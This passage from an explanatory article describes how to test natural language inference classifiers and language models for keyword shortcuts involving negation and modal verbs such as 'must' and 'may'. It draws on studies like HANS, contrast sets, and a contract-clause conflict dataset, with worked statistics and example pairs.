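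An epistemic version needs different wording. "Lena must have used the north gate" and "Lena may have used the north gate" work well, but "Lena need not have used the north gate" usually means that she used it but didn't have to. "Lena didn't necessarily use the north gate" is clearer, and "can't have used" is more natural than "must not have used".

### Making the sense of the verb clear

People often disagree about what a modal verb means in a short text. Owan, Gini and Kang (2022), in *Quirk or Palmer*, had three crowd workers label the sense of the modal verb in each of 4,540 conversational utterances. The workers agreed 58% of the time when they chose from eight categories, and only 60% of the time with three. For "That must have been terrible. Were you okay?", one chose inference, one necessity and one possibility. Some of the disagreement came from overlapping categories, such as inference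 and logical necessity, so 58% probably understates how well people understand the sentences.

The most common sense of a modal verb also depends on the kind of text. In those conversations, 479 of 520 labelled uses of "must" were epistemic. Henning, Macher and colleagues (2022) found the opposite in scientific papers, where annotators of their *MIST* dataset gave "must" the deontic label 444 times and the inference label only 63 times. A tester who copies sentences from one source may therefore test only one sense.

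*Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* (Başar, Matusevych and colleagues, 2026) tests whether seven language models distinguish the senses of "may" and "must". A language model represents each word in its context as a list of numbers. For each verb, Başar and colleagues averaged these lists over examples of the epistemic sense, and separately over examples of the root sense, which covers obligation, permission and ability. They then classified each new example by which average it was closer to, a task on which guessing would be right 50% of the time.

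RoBERTa, the base of several NLI classifiers in the previous section, was right on 100% of uses of "may" and 94% of uses of "must" when an earlier sentence made the verb's sense clear. GPT-2, an older text generator, scored 96% and 97%. Four much smaller models trained on little text scored between 38% and 74%.

On a dataset without the earlier sentence, GPT-2 largely defaulted to one sense for each verb. It was right on 99% of epistemic uses of "may" but only 26% of root uses, and on 99% of root uses of "must" but only 8% of epistemic ones. It favored the senses that are more common in the corpora of mostly written American English that Başar and colleagues cite, where 83% of uses of "may" are epistemic and 84% of uses of "must" are root. RoBERTa still got 98% for "may" and 90% for "must". Başar and colleagues think it did better because it can also use the words after the verb, such as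 "have" in "must have left".

This isn't an NLI test, and none of the models had NLI training. The result suggests that a classifier based on RoBERTa starts out with the information needed to tell the two senses apart. Only pairs like those above can show whether the classifier uses that information to choose a label. The pairs should include enough context to make the intended sense clear, because otherwise an error could come from the classifier picking the more common sense.

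### Accuracy on pairs that contain a modal verb

The RepEval 2017 competition on MultiNLI included an early check on modal verbs. Nangia and colleagues tagged 1,000 development pairs for features such as negation, long sentences and modal verbs, and calculated accuracy for each tag. The table compares the baseline (a bidirectional LSTM) with one of the best single models, by Chen and co-authors. The overall figures come from the test sets.

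| Model | Genres | All pairs | Pairs with a modal verb | Pairs with negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Matched | 67.0% | 66% | 71% |
| Baseline | Mismatched | 67.6% | 67% | 69% |
| Chen | Matched | 73.5% | 75% | 75% |
| Chen | Mismatched | 73.6% | 76% | 72% |

Accuracy on pairs with a modal verb was typical. Nangia and colleagues found no common tag much harder or easier than the rest, and took this as a sign that none of the models relied on a narrow feature of the data.

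That conclusion doesn't follow for keywords, because a shortcut can do well on ordinary pairs, as the museum example showed. Suppose 100 tagged pairs include 10 with "may" in the hypothesis, and 7 of those are neutral. A classifier that answers neutral for all 10 without considering the premise gets 70% of them right. If it also gets 70% of the other 90 right, its accuracy on the tagged pairs is a normal 70%.

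The tag is also very broad, because it applies whenever either sentence contains one of eight verbs, even if the verb doesn't affect the label. In Nangia and colleagues' example, the premise is that more government saving adds to the resources available for investment and "may" also lower interest rates. The hypothesis is only about the resources, so a classifier could ignore "may" and still predict the right label.

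### Direct tests of modal inferences

Direct tests of modal verbs in NLI seem rare, and the recent ones use large language models rather than small classifiers. In *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang (2024) found that even the best models they tested made basic errors with "might" and "must", though step-by-step reasoning helped. *Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance* (2025) tests modal logic with multiple-choice questions.

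The study by Ozeki and colleagues is closer to NLI because it uses premises and hypotheses. They wrote 11 patterns for obligation and permission and 8 for certainty and possibility, then filled them with content that was sensible, contrary to common sense or nonsensical. Five language models answered "entailment" or "non-entailment". The table shows the models' accuracy when they were given no examples and did not reason step by step.

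| Inference | Correct answer | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.3 70B | Phi-4 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required → permitted | Entailment | 57% | 38% | 82% | 68% | 38% |
| Permitted → required | Non-entailment | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| Not permitted → not required | Entailment | 100% | 82% | 100% | 93% | 87% |
| Not required → not permitted | Non-entailment | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 55% |
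| Certain → possible | Entailment | 92% | 62% | 97% | 93% | 40% |

Four of the five models never inferred an obligation from a permission, so they weren't ignoring modal meaning. They did poorly on the inference from obligation to permission but much better on the one in the third row, although the two are logically equivalent. A rule like "different modals mean no entailment" can't explain this difference, because the modals differ in the third row too.

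Ozeki and colleagues trace many of these errors to wording. Some hypotheses express permission as "You can choose to", and GPT-4o's explanation was that being able to choose to take care of your health doesn't follow from having to. That answer is reasonable, and the label that marks it wrong looks doubtful. But "can choose to" is only one of five wordings for permission. If all five were equally common, this wording could account for at most 20 of the 43 percentage points that GPT-4o lost, so GPT-4o probably also interpreted some of the other wordings as meaning that the act was optional.

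Content also affected accuracy. GPT-4o was right on 94% of the obligation and permission problems with sensible content, but on only 72% of those that went against common sense. A tester should therefore make sure plausible hypotheses aren't mostly entailments.

These results have limited bearing on keyword rules in small classifiers. The models are from 2024, and "non-entailment" combines neutral and contradiction, so the test can't show whether "may" pushes a model toward neutral rather than contradiction.

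Hasan and colleagues published a larger test in July 2026, with 29 models and 14,320 yes-or-no questions. In one type of item, the premise is that somebody must be at a party, and the question is whether it's probable that he will be there. The models answered 63% of these questions correctly on average, but only 45% when the premise had "might" instead of "must" and the inference no longer held.

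Most models leaned towards one answer, "yes" or "no", whatever the inference. Hasan and colleagues therefore scored each model by its accuracy on questions whose correct answer was "yes" or on those whose correct answer was "no", whichever was lower. Only 9 of the 29 models scored above 50%. The best, Gemma 4 31B, got 67.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 57.0%. Some questions were confusingly worded, such as those starting with "Does it not follow that", but only 10 models passed on the affirmative questions alone. Hasan and colleagues turned off step-by-step reasoning where they could, so the scores don't show how well the models do with it.

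A small classifier can also answer neutral too often in general, which would make it seem to follow the modal rule in the gate table. The tester should therefore also run the pairs without modal verbs, such as "Lena uses the north gate" followed by "Lena uses a gate". If the classifier gets those right and answers neutral only when both sentences contain "must", the verb is a likely cause.

### Adding "must" to everyday sentences

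The most striking results on modal keywords come from a different task. In *Deontological Keyword Bias*, Park, Lee and Choi (2025) asked language models whether a sentence was deontic, meaning it expressed an obligation. One dataset had everyday sentences, such as one about putting extra protein powder in a daughter's shake, and the other described people's roles and duties. The study used 445 sentences from each, with and without "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to".

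GPT-4o classified 2% of the everyday sentences as deontic when they had no modal expression, and 98% when they had either a modal or a negated modal such as "must not". For four of the other five models in the comparison, the share rose from at most 4% without a modal to between 86% and 96% with one. For Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from 0% to 54%.

Adding "must" also changes what a sentence means, so a large change in the answers isn't necessarily a mistake. "I must play with the boy's cars" suggests some kind of obligation, and "must not" expresses a prohibition, which is also deontic. To find out how much change is reasonable, Park and colleagues had 100 people rate how strongly sentences implied an obligation.

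| Sentences | People, no modal | People, with "must" | GPT-4o, no modal | GPT-4o, with modal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 1.90 | 3.33 | 0.10 | 4.90 |
| Roles and duties | 3.11 | 4.17 | 0.30 | 4.95 |

The table reports ratings from 0 to 5, but the paper describes the human study as using a scale from 1 to 5, so small differences between people and GPT-4o mean little. Large differences are still informative. "Must" raised ratings of everyday sentences by 1.43 points for people and 4.80 points for GPT-4o.

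The second row is better evidence of a keyword effect. People detected some obligation in the sentences about roles and duties even without a modal, but GPT-4o detected almost none. This difference doesn't depend on whether "must" adds an obligation, because the sentences don't contain the word.

The effect also depended on the question. When Park and colleagues defined obligation strictly, asking whether a sentence "mandates compliance in all cases", GPT-4o almost never answered yes for everyday sentences, with or without a modal. In a further test, the models read 110 scenarios in which somebody with an obligation faced an emergency, and judged whether the person still had to comply. Adding modal expressions made little difference to their answers.

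Giving the models examples with explanations reduced the effect. Averaged over six models, the share of everyday sentences with a modal that the models called deontic fell from 88% to 41% with two positive and two negative examples, and to 28% when Park and colleagues also asked for reasoning. GPT-4o's share was 62% without examples, compared with 98% in the earlier experiment. It fell to 6% with examples, and adding reasoning did not lower it further (8%). One negative example was "Parents should bring flowers to a dinner party". Such examples show the models what the researchers count as an obligation, so part of the improvement may come from a clearer definition rather than less attention to keywords.

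All the models are from 2024, and they judge single sentences rather than whether one sentence follows from another. Still, the results suggest another kind of NLI pair. "You must try the cheesecake" is usually a recommendation, so "You have a duty to try the cheesecake" doesn't follow from it. A classifier that labels this pair as entailment but handles the gate pairs correctly may be treating every "must" as an obligation.

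## Scoring the pairs and ruling out other explanations

A classifier can rely on a keyword rule without its total score revealing it, as the pairs about the mayor and the gate showed. In the invented results below, two classifiers labelled the same 100 groups of four pairs, with each group built like the library example.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Correct label | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
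| The library closed at eight. | The library was not open at seven. | Contradiction | 98% | 76% |
| The library closed at six. | The library was not open at seven. | Entailment | 12% | 73% |
| The library closed at eight. | The library was open at seven. | Entailment | 94% | 77% |
| The library closed at six. | The library was open at seven. | Contradiction | 96% | 74% |
| **All pairs** | | | 75% | 75% |
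| **Groups with all four right** | | | 11% | 45% |

Both classifiers have an accuracy of 75%, but A almost always answers contradiction when the hypothesis contains "not". A is right on 97% of contradictions and only 53% of entailments. A general preference for contradiction could also produce this gap, but A gets 94% of the entailments right when the hypothesis doesn't contain "not", which rules out that explanation.

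The last row is the share of groups a classifier labels entirely correctly. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, call this measure contrast consistency. A rule that uses only the hypothesis scores zero here, because it can't get both of the first two pairs in a group right. A classifier that ignored "not" would also score zero, so the tester still needs the cells to find out what went wrong. Gardner and colleagues note that such groups can reveal a failure but can't confirm that a classifier is sound, since nobody can write every relevant variation of a sentence.

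### How much consistency to expect

Consistency tends to rise with accuracy, so a tester has to read the two together. Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, work out the possible range for n groups of two pairs with a correct answers in total:

lowest = the larger of 0 and a − n

highest = a / 2, rounded down

With 100 groups and 130 correct answers, between 30 and 65 groups must be entirely right. To find out where in this range luck alone would put a classifier, they consider every way of spreading the correct answers over the pairs. The share of these ways that completes exactly c groups is

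P(c) = C(n, c) × C(n − c, a − 2c) × 2^(a − 2c) / C(2n, a)

where C(n, c) is the number of ways to choose c things from n. The numerator counts the choices of complete groups, then of groups with one correct answer, then of which answer is correct in each of those. Adding up P for every value up to the observed one gives what they call relative consistency.

In their example, a model with 130 correct answers and 45 complete groups has a relative consistency of 93%. Another model with 150 correct answers and 55 complete groups does better on both measures, but its relative consistency is only 37%. For the groups of four in the table above, 300 correct answers spread at random would complete about 31 groups. Classifier A completed far fewer, only 11, as we'd expect from a rule whose success on one pair in a group makes it fail on another. The calculation treats all pairs as equally hard, which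 they never are, so only very low or very high values are informative.

Johnson and Marasović also applied the measure to CondaQA, a set of reading questions about what negated statements imply. They paired each original question with a version that had the negation removed from its text. The smaller of two question-answering models got both versions right 42% of the time, with a relative consistency of 10%. The larger model got both right 61% of the time, with a relative consistency of 89%. The smaller model may often have given the same answer with or without the negation, but the 10% figure alone can't establish that.

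### Sampling error

The sampling error depends on the number of groups. For a measured share p and n groups, the 95% margin is roughly

±1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 100 groups and a share of 50%, the margin is 9.8 percentage points either way. Classifier B's consistency therefore lies between 35% and 55%, and A's between 5% and 17%, which is enough to tell them apart. But 100 groups are too few to distinguish 50% from 55%, and reducing the margin to five points takes nearly 400.

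The 400 pairs in the table are not independent tests, because pairs in a group share most of their words. A classifier that handles the word "library" badly could get several pairs in a group wrong for that reason alone. Similarly, 100 groups would not be independent if they all described the same ten events with different names.

### Changes in probability

A keyword can influence a classifier without changing the predicted label. Suppose the premise is "The library closed at six" and the classifier gives contradiction a probability of 0.45 for "The library was not open at seven" but 0.10 for "The library was shut at seven". It might still predict entailment both times, and a count of correct labels would miss the effect. So it helps to record the change for each group:

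Δp = P(contradiction | version without "not") − P(contradiction | version with "not")

Here Δp is −0.35. If the average over 100 groups is −0.20 and the individual changes have a standard deviation of 0.30, the standard error is 0.30 / √100 = 0.03. The average is then almost seven standard errors from zero, too far for chance to be a plausible explanation. This is a paired t-test, which is fairly sensitive because it compares each sentence with its own rewording.

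If the tester deletes "not" instead of rewording the sentence, the warning sign is a Δp close to zero.

Ravuru and Srivastava use the version with rewording to test whether a classifier relies on a pattern in its training data. In MultiNLI, for example, the odds of contradiction are 2.86 times as high for pairs with "never" as for pairs without it. Of the ten patterns they tested, nine affected BERT's predictions and six affected RoBERTa's. RoBERTa didn't rely on the patterns associated with contradiction, although BERT, trained on the same data, did. When a pair contained several suspicious patterns, their system removed them together, so part of an effect attributed to "never" could come from another pattern removed with it.

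### Five other explanations for a failure

A classifier may fail on pairs with "not" mostly for reasons unrelated to the word, even when the failure is large and statistically reliable. Each of the main alternative explanations is fairly easy to check.

| Other explanation | Check |
|---|---|
| The classifier answers entailment because the hypothesis repeats the premise's words. | Reword the hypothesis so that it shares fewer words with the premise, and keep "not". |
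| The sentence construction is rare in the training data. | Use the same construction without "not". |
| The nouns or verbs are rare in the training data. | Choose words that are common there, and repeat the test with other words. |
| The classifier prefers one label in general. | Count how often it predicts each label on pairs without the keyword. |
| The supposedly correct label (the gold label) is doubtful. | Have several people label the pair without telling them the intended answer. |

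The same checks apply to modal verbs, with "must" or "may" in place of "not". They matter more for modals because sentences about obligations tend to use unusual constructions, and annotators have more trouble agreeing on the labels.

### What HANS measured

The best-known attempt to isolate a single shortcut is HANS, a challenge set about word overlap. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced it, with 1,000 pairs from each of 30 templates. In half of the templates, the premise entails a hypothesis made up of its own words, as in "The lawyer was advised by the actor" and "The actor advised the lawyer". In the other half, the hypothesis also reuses the premise's words but doesn't follow from it, as in "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors". A classifier that predicts entailment whenever the words overlap gets the first half right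 and the second half wrong.

The pairs were designed to rule out several of the explanations in the table. Every noun was a plausible subject or object of the verbs it appeared with, so a classifier couldn't reject a hypothesis just for being absurd, such as one about a book reading a student. Each verb appeared at least 50 times in MultiNLI's training data in each construction used in the pairs. Neutral and contradiction were merged into "non-entailment" because people could reasonably choose either for many of the pairs.

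On HANS, four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, were almost always right on the half of the examples where the answer was entailment. On the other half, most of their scores were below 10%, where guessing would give 50%. Crowd workers got 76% right overall, and three linguists got 97%. The workers did about equally well on both halves (75% and 77%), so their mistakes don't seem to come from an overlap rule.

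Negation complicates even this result. In MultiNLI's training data, McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 pairs that support the overlap rule and only 261 that contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis doesn't, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A classifier can label these pairs correctly by learning that a negation in the premise alone means contradiction, while still applying the overlap rule elsewhere. One shortcut can therefore keep a classifier relying on another, so a tester who examines only one may misjudge both.

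A single trained model is also a poor basis for conclusions about a whole type of model. BERT scored 0% on pairs with swapped subject and object, like the one with the doctors and the lawyer. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, then trained 100 copies of BERT on MultiNLI, changing only the starting values of the final layer and the order of the training examples. All of them scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MultiNLI, but their scores on the swapped pairs ranged from 0% to 66%. The sampling margin above doesn't include this variation, which doesn't matter when testing one finished classifier, but anyone who retrains that classifier has to run the test again.

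### The same overlap with different sentences

Joshi and colleagues compared HANS with ordinary MultiNLI pairs in which the premise contains more than 80% of the hypothesis's words. If word overlap were the only difficulty, classifiers should do about equally well on both sets.

| Model | HANS, entailment | HANS, non-entailment | MultiNLI, entailment | MultiNLI, non-entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
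| BERT-base | 99.2% | 12.9% | 96.4% | 82.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 99.9% | 56.2% | 97.1% | 93.6% |

RoBERTa-large misclassified 43.8% of the non-entailed pairs from HANS, but only 6.4% of those from MultiNLI. Joshi and colleagues attribute this gap to constructions in HANS that are rare in MultiNLI, such as passives and sentences starting with "Probably". A classifier that hasn't learned how "Probably" changes a sentence's meaning may rely on word overlap instead, but its errors are then partly due to the unfamiliar word.

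I wouldn't take the 93.6% as a measure of RoBERTa's independence from overlap either. If MultiNLI's development pairs resemble its training pairs, many of the non-entailed ones have a negation only in the premise, and a classifier that has learned to associate that pattern with non-entailment can get them right without understanding them. The overlap rule probably causes fewer errors on ordinary text than HANS suggests, but the classifier probably relies on it more than the MultiNLI subset suggests.

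The same uncertainty affects any challenge set for "not" or "must", because its pairs also differ from ordinary ones in other words and constructions. If a classifier gets 40% of negated pairs wrong, but also gets 35% wrong on the same constructions without "not", the word can account for only about five points of the 40% error rate. It's therefore worth collecting naturally occurring counterexamples as well as writing new ones, and reporting the two scores separately.

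### Training on a few challenge items

A failure may mean that the training data lacked the right examples, or that the model can't learn the distinction. To find out which, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, train the classifier further on a small number of challenge items, then test it on new challenge items and on the original test set.

If both scores end up high, the original data probably lacked examples like those in the challenge set. If the challenge score doesn't change, the model may be the problem. If the original score falls, the classifier learns conflicting patterns from the two datasets, for instance because their labels are distributed differently.

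A stress test by Naik and colleagues adds "and false is not true" to each hypothesis. An LSTM-based model called ESIM recovered more than 90% of the accuracy it lost on this test after further training on only 100 examples, less than 0.03% of the size of MultiNLI's training set. Its MultiNLI score stayed high. The model must therefore have been able to handle the clause before the extra training. Further training hardly helped with misspelled words, however.

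A quick recovery can be misleading, though. ESIM also appeared to learn arithmetic from 100 examples, but it lost some accuracy on MultiNLI. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules could correctly label more than 80% of that arithmetic challenge set. For example, 35% of its hypotheses contained "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those were neutral. They also warn that the method is not very informative for a set in which nearly all items have the same label, because the classifier can learn to give that answer.

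In *Diversify Your Datasets*, Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019) followed up on this problem with test items that differed from the training items in a controlled way. Their BERT classifier seemed to master number comparisons after about 10,000 examples. But when they trained it on numbers from 30 to 49 and tested it on numbers from 60 to 79 or 200 to 299, its accuracy stayed below 70% even after 20,000 examples. It had apparently memorized which training numbers were larger. On pairs like "I baked him a cake" and "I baked a cake for him", the classifier transferred what it had learned to new verbs, but it did worse on complex sentences if it had trained only on simple ones.

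A tester can do the same with negation by training on "did not" and testing on "never" or "failed to", or by training on short sentences and testing on long ones. For modal verbs, the tester could train on "must" and test on "is required to".

Further training can also replace one shortcut with another or lower scores on the original task. McCoy and colleagues trained BERT on HANS-like pairs but left out the passive sentences that were entailments, and BERT then got 0% of those right. The passives still in the training data were all non-entailments, so BERT may have learned to reject every passive. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021), on inference from tables, reports that training on up to 300 altered examples raised scores on the altered test items but lowered them on the original test sets.

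### Deleting whole classes of words

A cruder check, which requires no new sentences, is to delete every word of one class, such as nouns or verbs. Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2021) did this to MultiNLI in *NLI Data Sanity Check*. The resulting pairs often make no sense, so a classifier that still labels them correctly is probably using clues that have little to do with the meaning of the full sentences. The table gives BERT's accuracy, which was 83.7% on the intact data.

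| Deleted words | Deleted from training data only | Deleted from test data only | Deleted from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 80.7% | 69.8% | 73.4% |
| Verbs | 81.4% | 74.0% | 76.3% |
| Adverbs | 80.2% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Determiners | 83.2% | 79.3% | 81.3% |

BERT labelled nearly 70% of the test pairs correctly with all nouns removed. Talman and colleagues take this as evidence that MultiNLI contains many artifacts. It probably does, but some of the remaining words carry real information. In one pair that BERT still labelled correctly, the premise ended in "not all are" and the hypothesis was "Every single is a." A person might well guess contradiction too, because "not all" conflicts with "every."

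Adverbs are the most relevant class here because part-of-speech taggers normally put "not" and "never" among them. The test data contained 17,639 adverbs and 81,882 nouns, yet deleting the adverbs reduced accuracy almost as much as deleting the nouns, so the loss per deleted word was nearly four times as large. This is consistent with a strong reliance on negation, but the original label is often wrong once "not" is gone, so we can't tell from this result whether the reliance is a mistake. Modal verbs normally count as verbs, and Talman and colleagues didn't delete them separately, so the experiment didn't measure the effect of deleting "must" or "may" alone.

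The test is better suited to comparing datasets. RoBERTa-large's score on the first part of ANLI, for which people wrote hypotheses to fool a classifier, fell from 73.8% to 43.7% when the nouns were removed. This loss of 30 points, compared with 14 for BERT on MultiNLI, suggests that ANLI has fewer clues outside the nouns, though the two results come from different models.

Talman and colleagues recommend three other checks for any new dataset: a hypothesis-only baseline, shuffling the words, and swapping premise and hypothesis. The swap is useful for negation because two contradictory sentences contradict each other in either order. A classifier that reacts only to "not" in the hypothesis will often change its answer when the swap moves the word to the premise, but the swap won't detect a classifier that reacts whenever exactly one of the sentences contains "not".

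### When people disagree about the label

Finally, a pair may look like a failure because its gold label is questionable. One MultiNLI premise is about the uncertainty in even the best-designed epidemiological studies, and the hypothesis is "Most studies are not planned well." Of 100 people, 53 chose neutral, 41 contradiction and 6 entailment. A classifier that predicts contradiction may be relying on "not", or it may be interpreting the pair as those 41 people did.

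If negation regularly confused people in this way, many apparent keyword errors would be in doubt. Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, tested this on 3,113 pairs from SNLI and MultiNLI with 100 labels each, from a collection called ChaosNLI. The measure of disagreement was entropy:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

Here p is the share of people who chose each label. H is 0 if everybody agrees and 1.585 if the three labels are equally popular.

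A program marked the pairs for negation, quantifiers such as "every" and "few", and words such as "only" that affect which inferences are valid. Disagreement was slightly higher for hypotheses containing words that reverse or block the usual inference from specific to general. But the kinds of these words in a hypothesis explained only 3.3% to 3.6% of the variation in entropy. A model with 20 features from both sentences explained 5%. Choi also used those features to guess which of two pairs had more disagreement, with one pair from above the median and one from below it. The guesses were right about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

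So a tester can't excuse a large failure on negated pairs by saying that negation makes the labels unreliable. The presence of "not" also doesn't identify which pairs are doubtful, so the tester still has to ask several people. The study covers only pairs on which three of the five original annotators had agreed, and the small difference between groups of hypotheses could partly come from the program's tagging errors. The features didn't include modal verbs, but people often disagreed about the sense of "must" in conversations, so the labels for modal pairs need at least as much checking.

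## Using a classifier on contracts and other new domains

A keyword rule that raises a classifier's score on standard test data can fail on contracts, because "not" may be a much weaker clue there. This is an example of domain shift, a difference between the text a classifier was trained on and the text its users give it.

In an invented training set, the three labels are equally common, and "not" occurs in 30% of contradictions and 10% of other pairs. A pair with "not" is then a contradiction with probability

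P(contradiction | "not") = (1/3 × 0.30) / (1/3 × 0.30 + 2/3 × 0.10) = 0.60

Now suppose a company uses the classifier to look for conflicts between contract clauses. Only 10% of the pairs conflict. Contracts are full of prohibitions and disclaimers, so "not" occurs in 50% of the conflicting pairs and 40% of the rest:

P(contradiction | "not") = (0.10 × 0.50) / (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.40) = 0.12

Out of 1,000 contract pairs, 100 of them real conflicts, a classifier that predicts contradiction whenever it finds "not" would flag 410. Of those, 360 would be false alarms, and the classifier would miss half of the real conflicts. On the training data, the same rule separates contradictions from other pairs with 70% accuracy, slightly better than the 67% from never predicting contradiction. On the contracts, it gets 59%, compared with 90% from never predicting contradiction.

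The probability falls partly because conflicts are rarer and partly because "not" is less strongly associated with them. It would be 0.25 if only the share of conflicts had changed, and 0.38 if only the use of "not" had changed. A developer who knows that conflicts are rare can require a higher contradiction score before the system flags a pair, but that doesn't make "not" a more reliable sign of conflict.

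### Why testing on other genres misses the problem

A good score on MultiNLI's five unseen genres is evidence that a classifier can handle unfamiliar topics and styles, but not that it can do without the habits of the workers who wrote the hypotheses. Workers followed the same protocol for all ten genres, so each label makes up about a third of the pairs in every genre, and a worker in a hurry can add "not" to a sentence about a travel guide as easily as to one about a phone call. The hypothesis-only baseline did almost as well on the new genres as on the familiar ones.

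Those habits can appear even in a specialist field. In *Lessons from Natural Language Inference in the Clinical Domain*, Romanov and Shivade (2018) followed SNLI's protocol to build MedNLI. Four clinicians wrote the hypotheses for 4,683 sentences from hospital notes. In *MedNLI Is Not Immune*, Herlihy and Rudinger (2021) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, and it scored 62.6%, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

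The clinicians often contradicted a premise by denying an illness or describing good health, in phrases like "no history of falls" and "normal heart rhythm". Of the pairs that fit this pattern, 83.8% were contradictions. The instructions may have encouraged this habit, because their example of a false sentence described a diabetic patient's insulin levels as "normal without any medications".

A classifier can still do poorly in a new domain where the data has similar artifacts. Romanov and Shivade also trained three models on SNLI or a single MultiNLI genre and tested them on MedNLI. The models were 21 to 29 percentage points less accurate than when trained on MedNLI. ESIM, for example, scored 73.1% after training on MedNLI but only 50.3% after training on SNLI. A rule linking negation with contradiction should have helped on MedNLI, so most of the loss probably came from other causes, such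 as medical terms, abbreviations and laboratory values.

Even models trained on MedNLI missed some negations. Given a note that a patient "denied headache", they labelled "Patient has headaches" as neutral instead of contradiction. A tester who counts only "no" and "not" would overlook "denied". MedNLI contains few modal verbs, so it can't be used to test how well a classifier handles "must" or "may" in clinical text.

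### A caption-trained classifier on contract clauses

Ichida and Meneguzzi (2020), in *Detecting Logical Relation In Contract Clauses*, tested a classifier on text much further from its training data. They trained a transformer with 20 million parameters on SNLI alone, with no pretraining. It labelled 82.1% of SNLI's test pairs correctly. They then gave it pairs of conflicting contract clauses, using each clause once as the premise and once as the hypothesis.

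The clauses came from the norm conflict dataset by Aires and colleagues. A norm here is a contract rule that requires, permits or forbids something. A web tool showed a person a clause from a real business contract, and the person wrote a second clause that conflicted with it. The dataset has four types of conflict:

- **Deontic modality:** the clauses describe the same act but differ in what they require or allow. In one pair, a design process "may" amend the specifications in one clause and "shall not" in the other.
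- **Deontic structure:** the clauses differ in both modal meaning and sentence structure.
- **Deontic object:** the required acts differ. One pair sets two deadlines for the same prototype, May 1 and June 12.
- **Object conditional:** the conditions differ. One clause requires a building to meet legal standards, and the other requires this only if the parties have agreed to it.

Ichida and Meneguzzi report that the classifier detected differences in strength between modal verbs. They give three examples in which one clause has "may" and the other has "shall" or "will". The table shows the probability of entailment in each direction.

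| Act | Stronger verb | From the stronger verb to "may" | From "may" to the stronger verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying property taxes | shall | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Delivering products | shall | 0.71 | 0.30 |
| Keeping original documents | will | 0.59 | 0.91 |

If "shall" and "will" express obligations, all three pairs are entailments from the obligation to "may" and neutral in the reverse direction. The two pairs with "shall" have higher entailment scores in the correct direction. But the classifier still gave entailment a probability of 0.88 when the premise permitted paying the taxes and the hypothesis required it. In the reverse direction, it switched to neutral only for the delivery pair, with a probability of 0.53.

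The scores for "will" are the wrong way round. Ichida and Meneguzzi suspect that the classifier didn't recognize the word well, because SNLI's sentences are in the present tense. SNLI contains very few modal verbs, so the same doubt applies to "shall". The classifier had so little training on the word that the difference between the two directions may be accidental, and two examples can't rule this out.

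The classifier also often failed to recognize contradictions when the negation was in the premise. Ichida and Meneguzzi suggest that SNLI may have too few such pairs. A rule that looks for "not" only in the hypothesis would produce the same failure.

In the most striking error, which involved no negation, the premise was "The arbitration shall be conducted in Tampa, Florida", and the hypothesis named St. Petersburg, Florida, instead. The classifier gave entailment a probability of 0.92 and contradiction only 0.02. From the conflicts about acts and conditions, Ichida and Meneguzzi conclude that the classifier based its predictions on keywords such as modal verbs and "not". They think it tended to disregard what the clauses required when the clauses expressed the same requirement in different words.

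### Other explanations for the contract results

This conclusion is plausible, but the examples are weak evidence for it. The paper gives no overall accuracy, so we can't tell how typical they are. Ichida and Meneguzzi also tested only pairs that conflict, so they couldn't measure how often the classifier would flag harmless clauses. People wrote the conflicts deliberately, and may often have done so by adding "not" or changing a modal verb. That would make a keyword rule look better than it would on conflicts that arise by accident.

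Word overlap explains the Tampa pair just as well as keywords do. The sentences are identical except for the city, so a classifier that predicts entailment for similar sentences would make the same error, as would one that has rarely encountered either city and doesn't distinguish them. A pair about a company called Teknika is better evidence for the keyword rule. In the premise, Teknika will notify another company of a "Triggering Event", and in the hypothesis it "shall not" notify that company of any "regular event". A duty to report one kind of event doesn't conflict with a ban on reporting another, yet the classifier gave contradiction a probability of 0.98.

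In another pair, a company cooperates in "no shipping procedures" in the premise and "all shipping procedures" in the hypothesis. The classifier correctly gave contradiction a probability of 0.88. Neither a simple overlap rule nor a rule that looks for negation only in the hypothesis explains this result, because the sentences overlap and the negation is in the premise. The classifier may have learned that "no" in one sentence and "all" in the other tend to go with contradiction.

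The pairs below could separate the three explanations for the Tampa error. They assume a single arbitration in one place.

- **Keyword rule:** contradiction if the hypothesis contains "not", and entailment otherwise.
- **Overlap rule:** entailment if most of the hypothesis's words are in the premise, and neutral otherwise.
- **Unfamiliar names:** this classifier understands everything except city names, and treats Tampa and St. Petersburg as the same place.

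| Premise | Hypothesis | Correct | Keyword rule | Overlap rule | Unfamiliar names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The arbitration shall be conducted in Tampa. | The arbitration shall be conducted in St. Petersburg. | C | E | E | E |
| The arbitration shall be conducted in Tampa. | The arbitration shall not be conducted in St. Petersburg. | E | C | E | C |
| The arbitration shall be conducted in Tampa. | The arbitration shall not be conducted in Tampa. | C | C | E | C |
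| The arbitration shall be conducted indoors. | The arbitration shall be conducted outdoors. | C | E | E | C |
| The arbitration shall be conducted in Tampa. | The parties must not arbitrate outside Tampa. | E | C | N | E |

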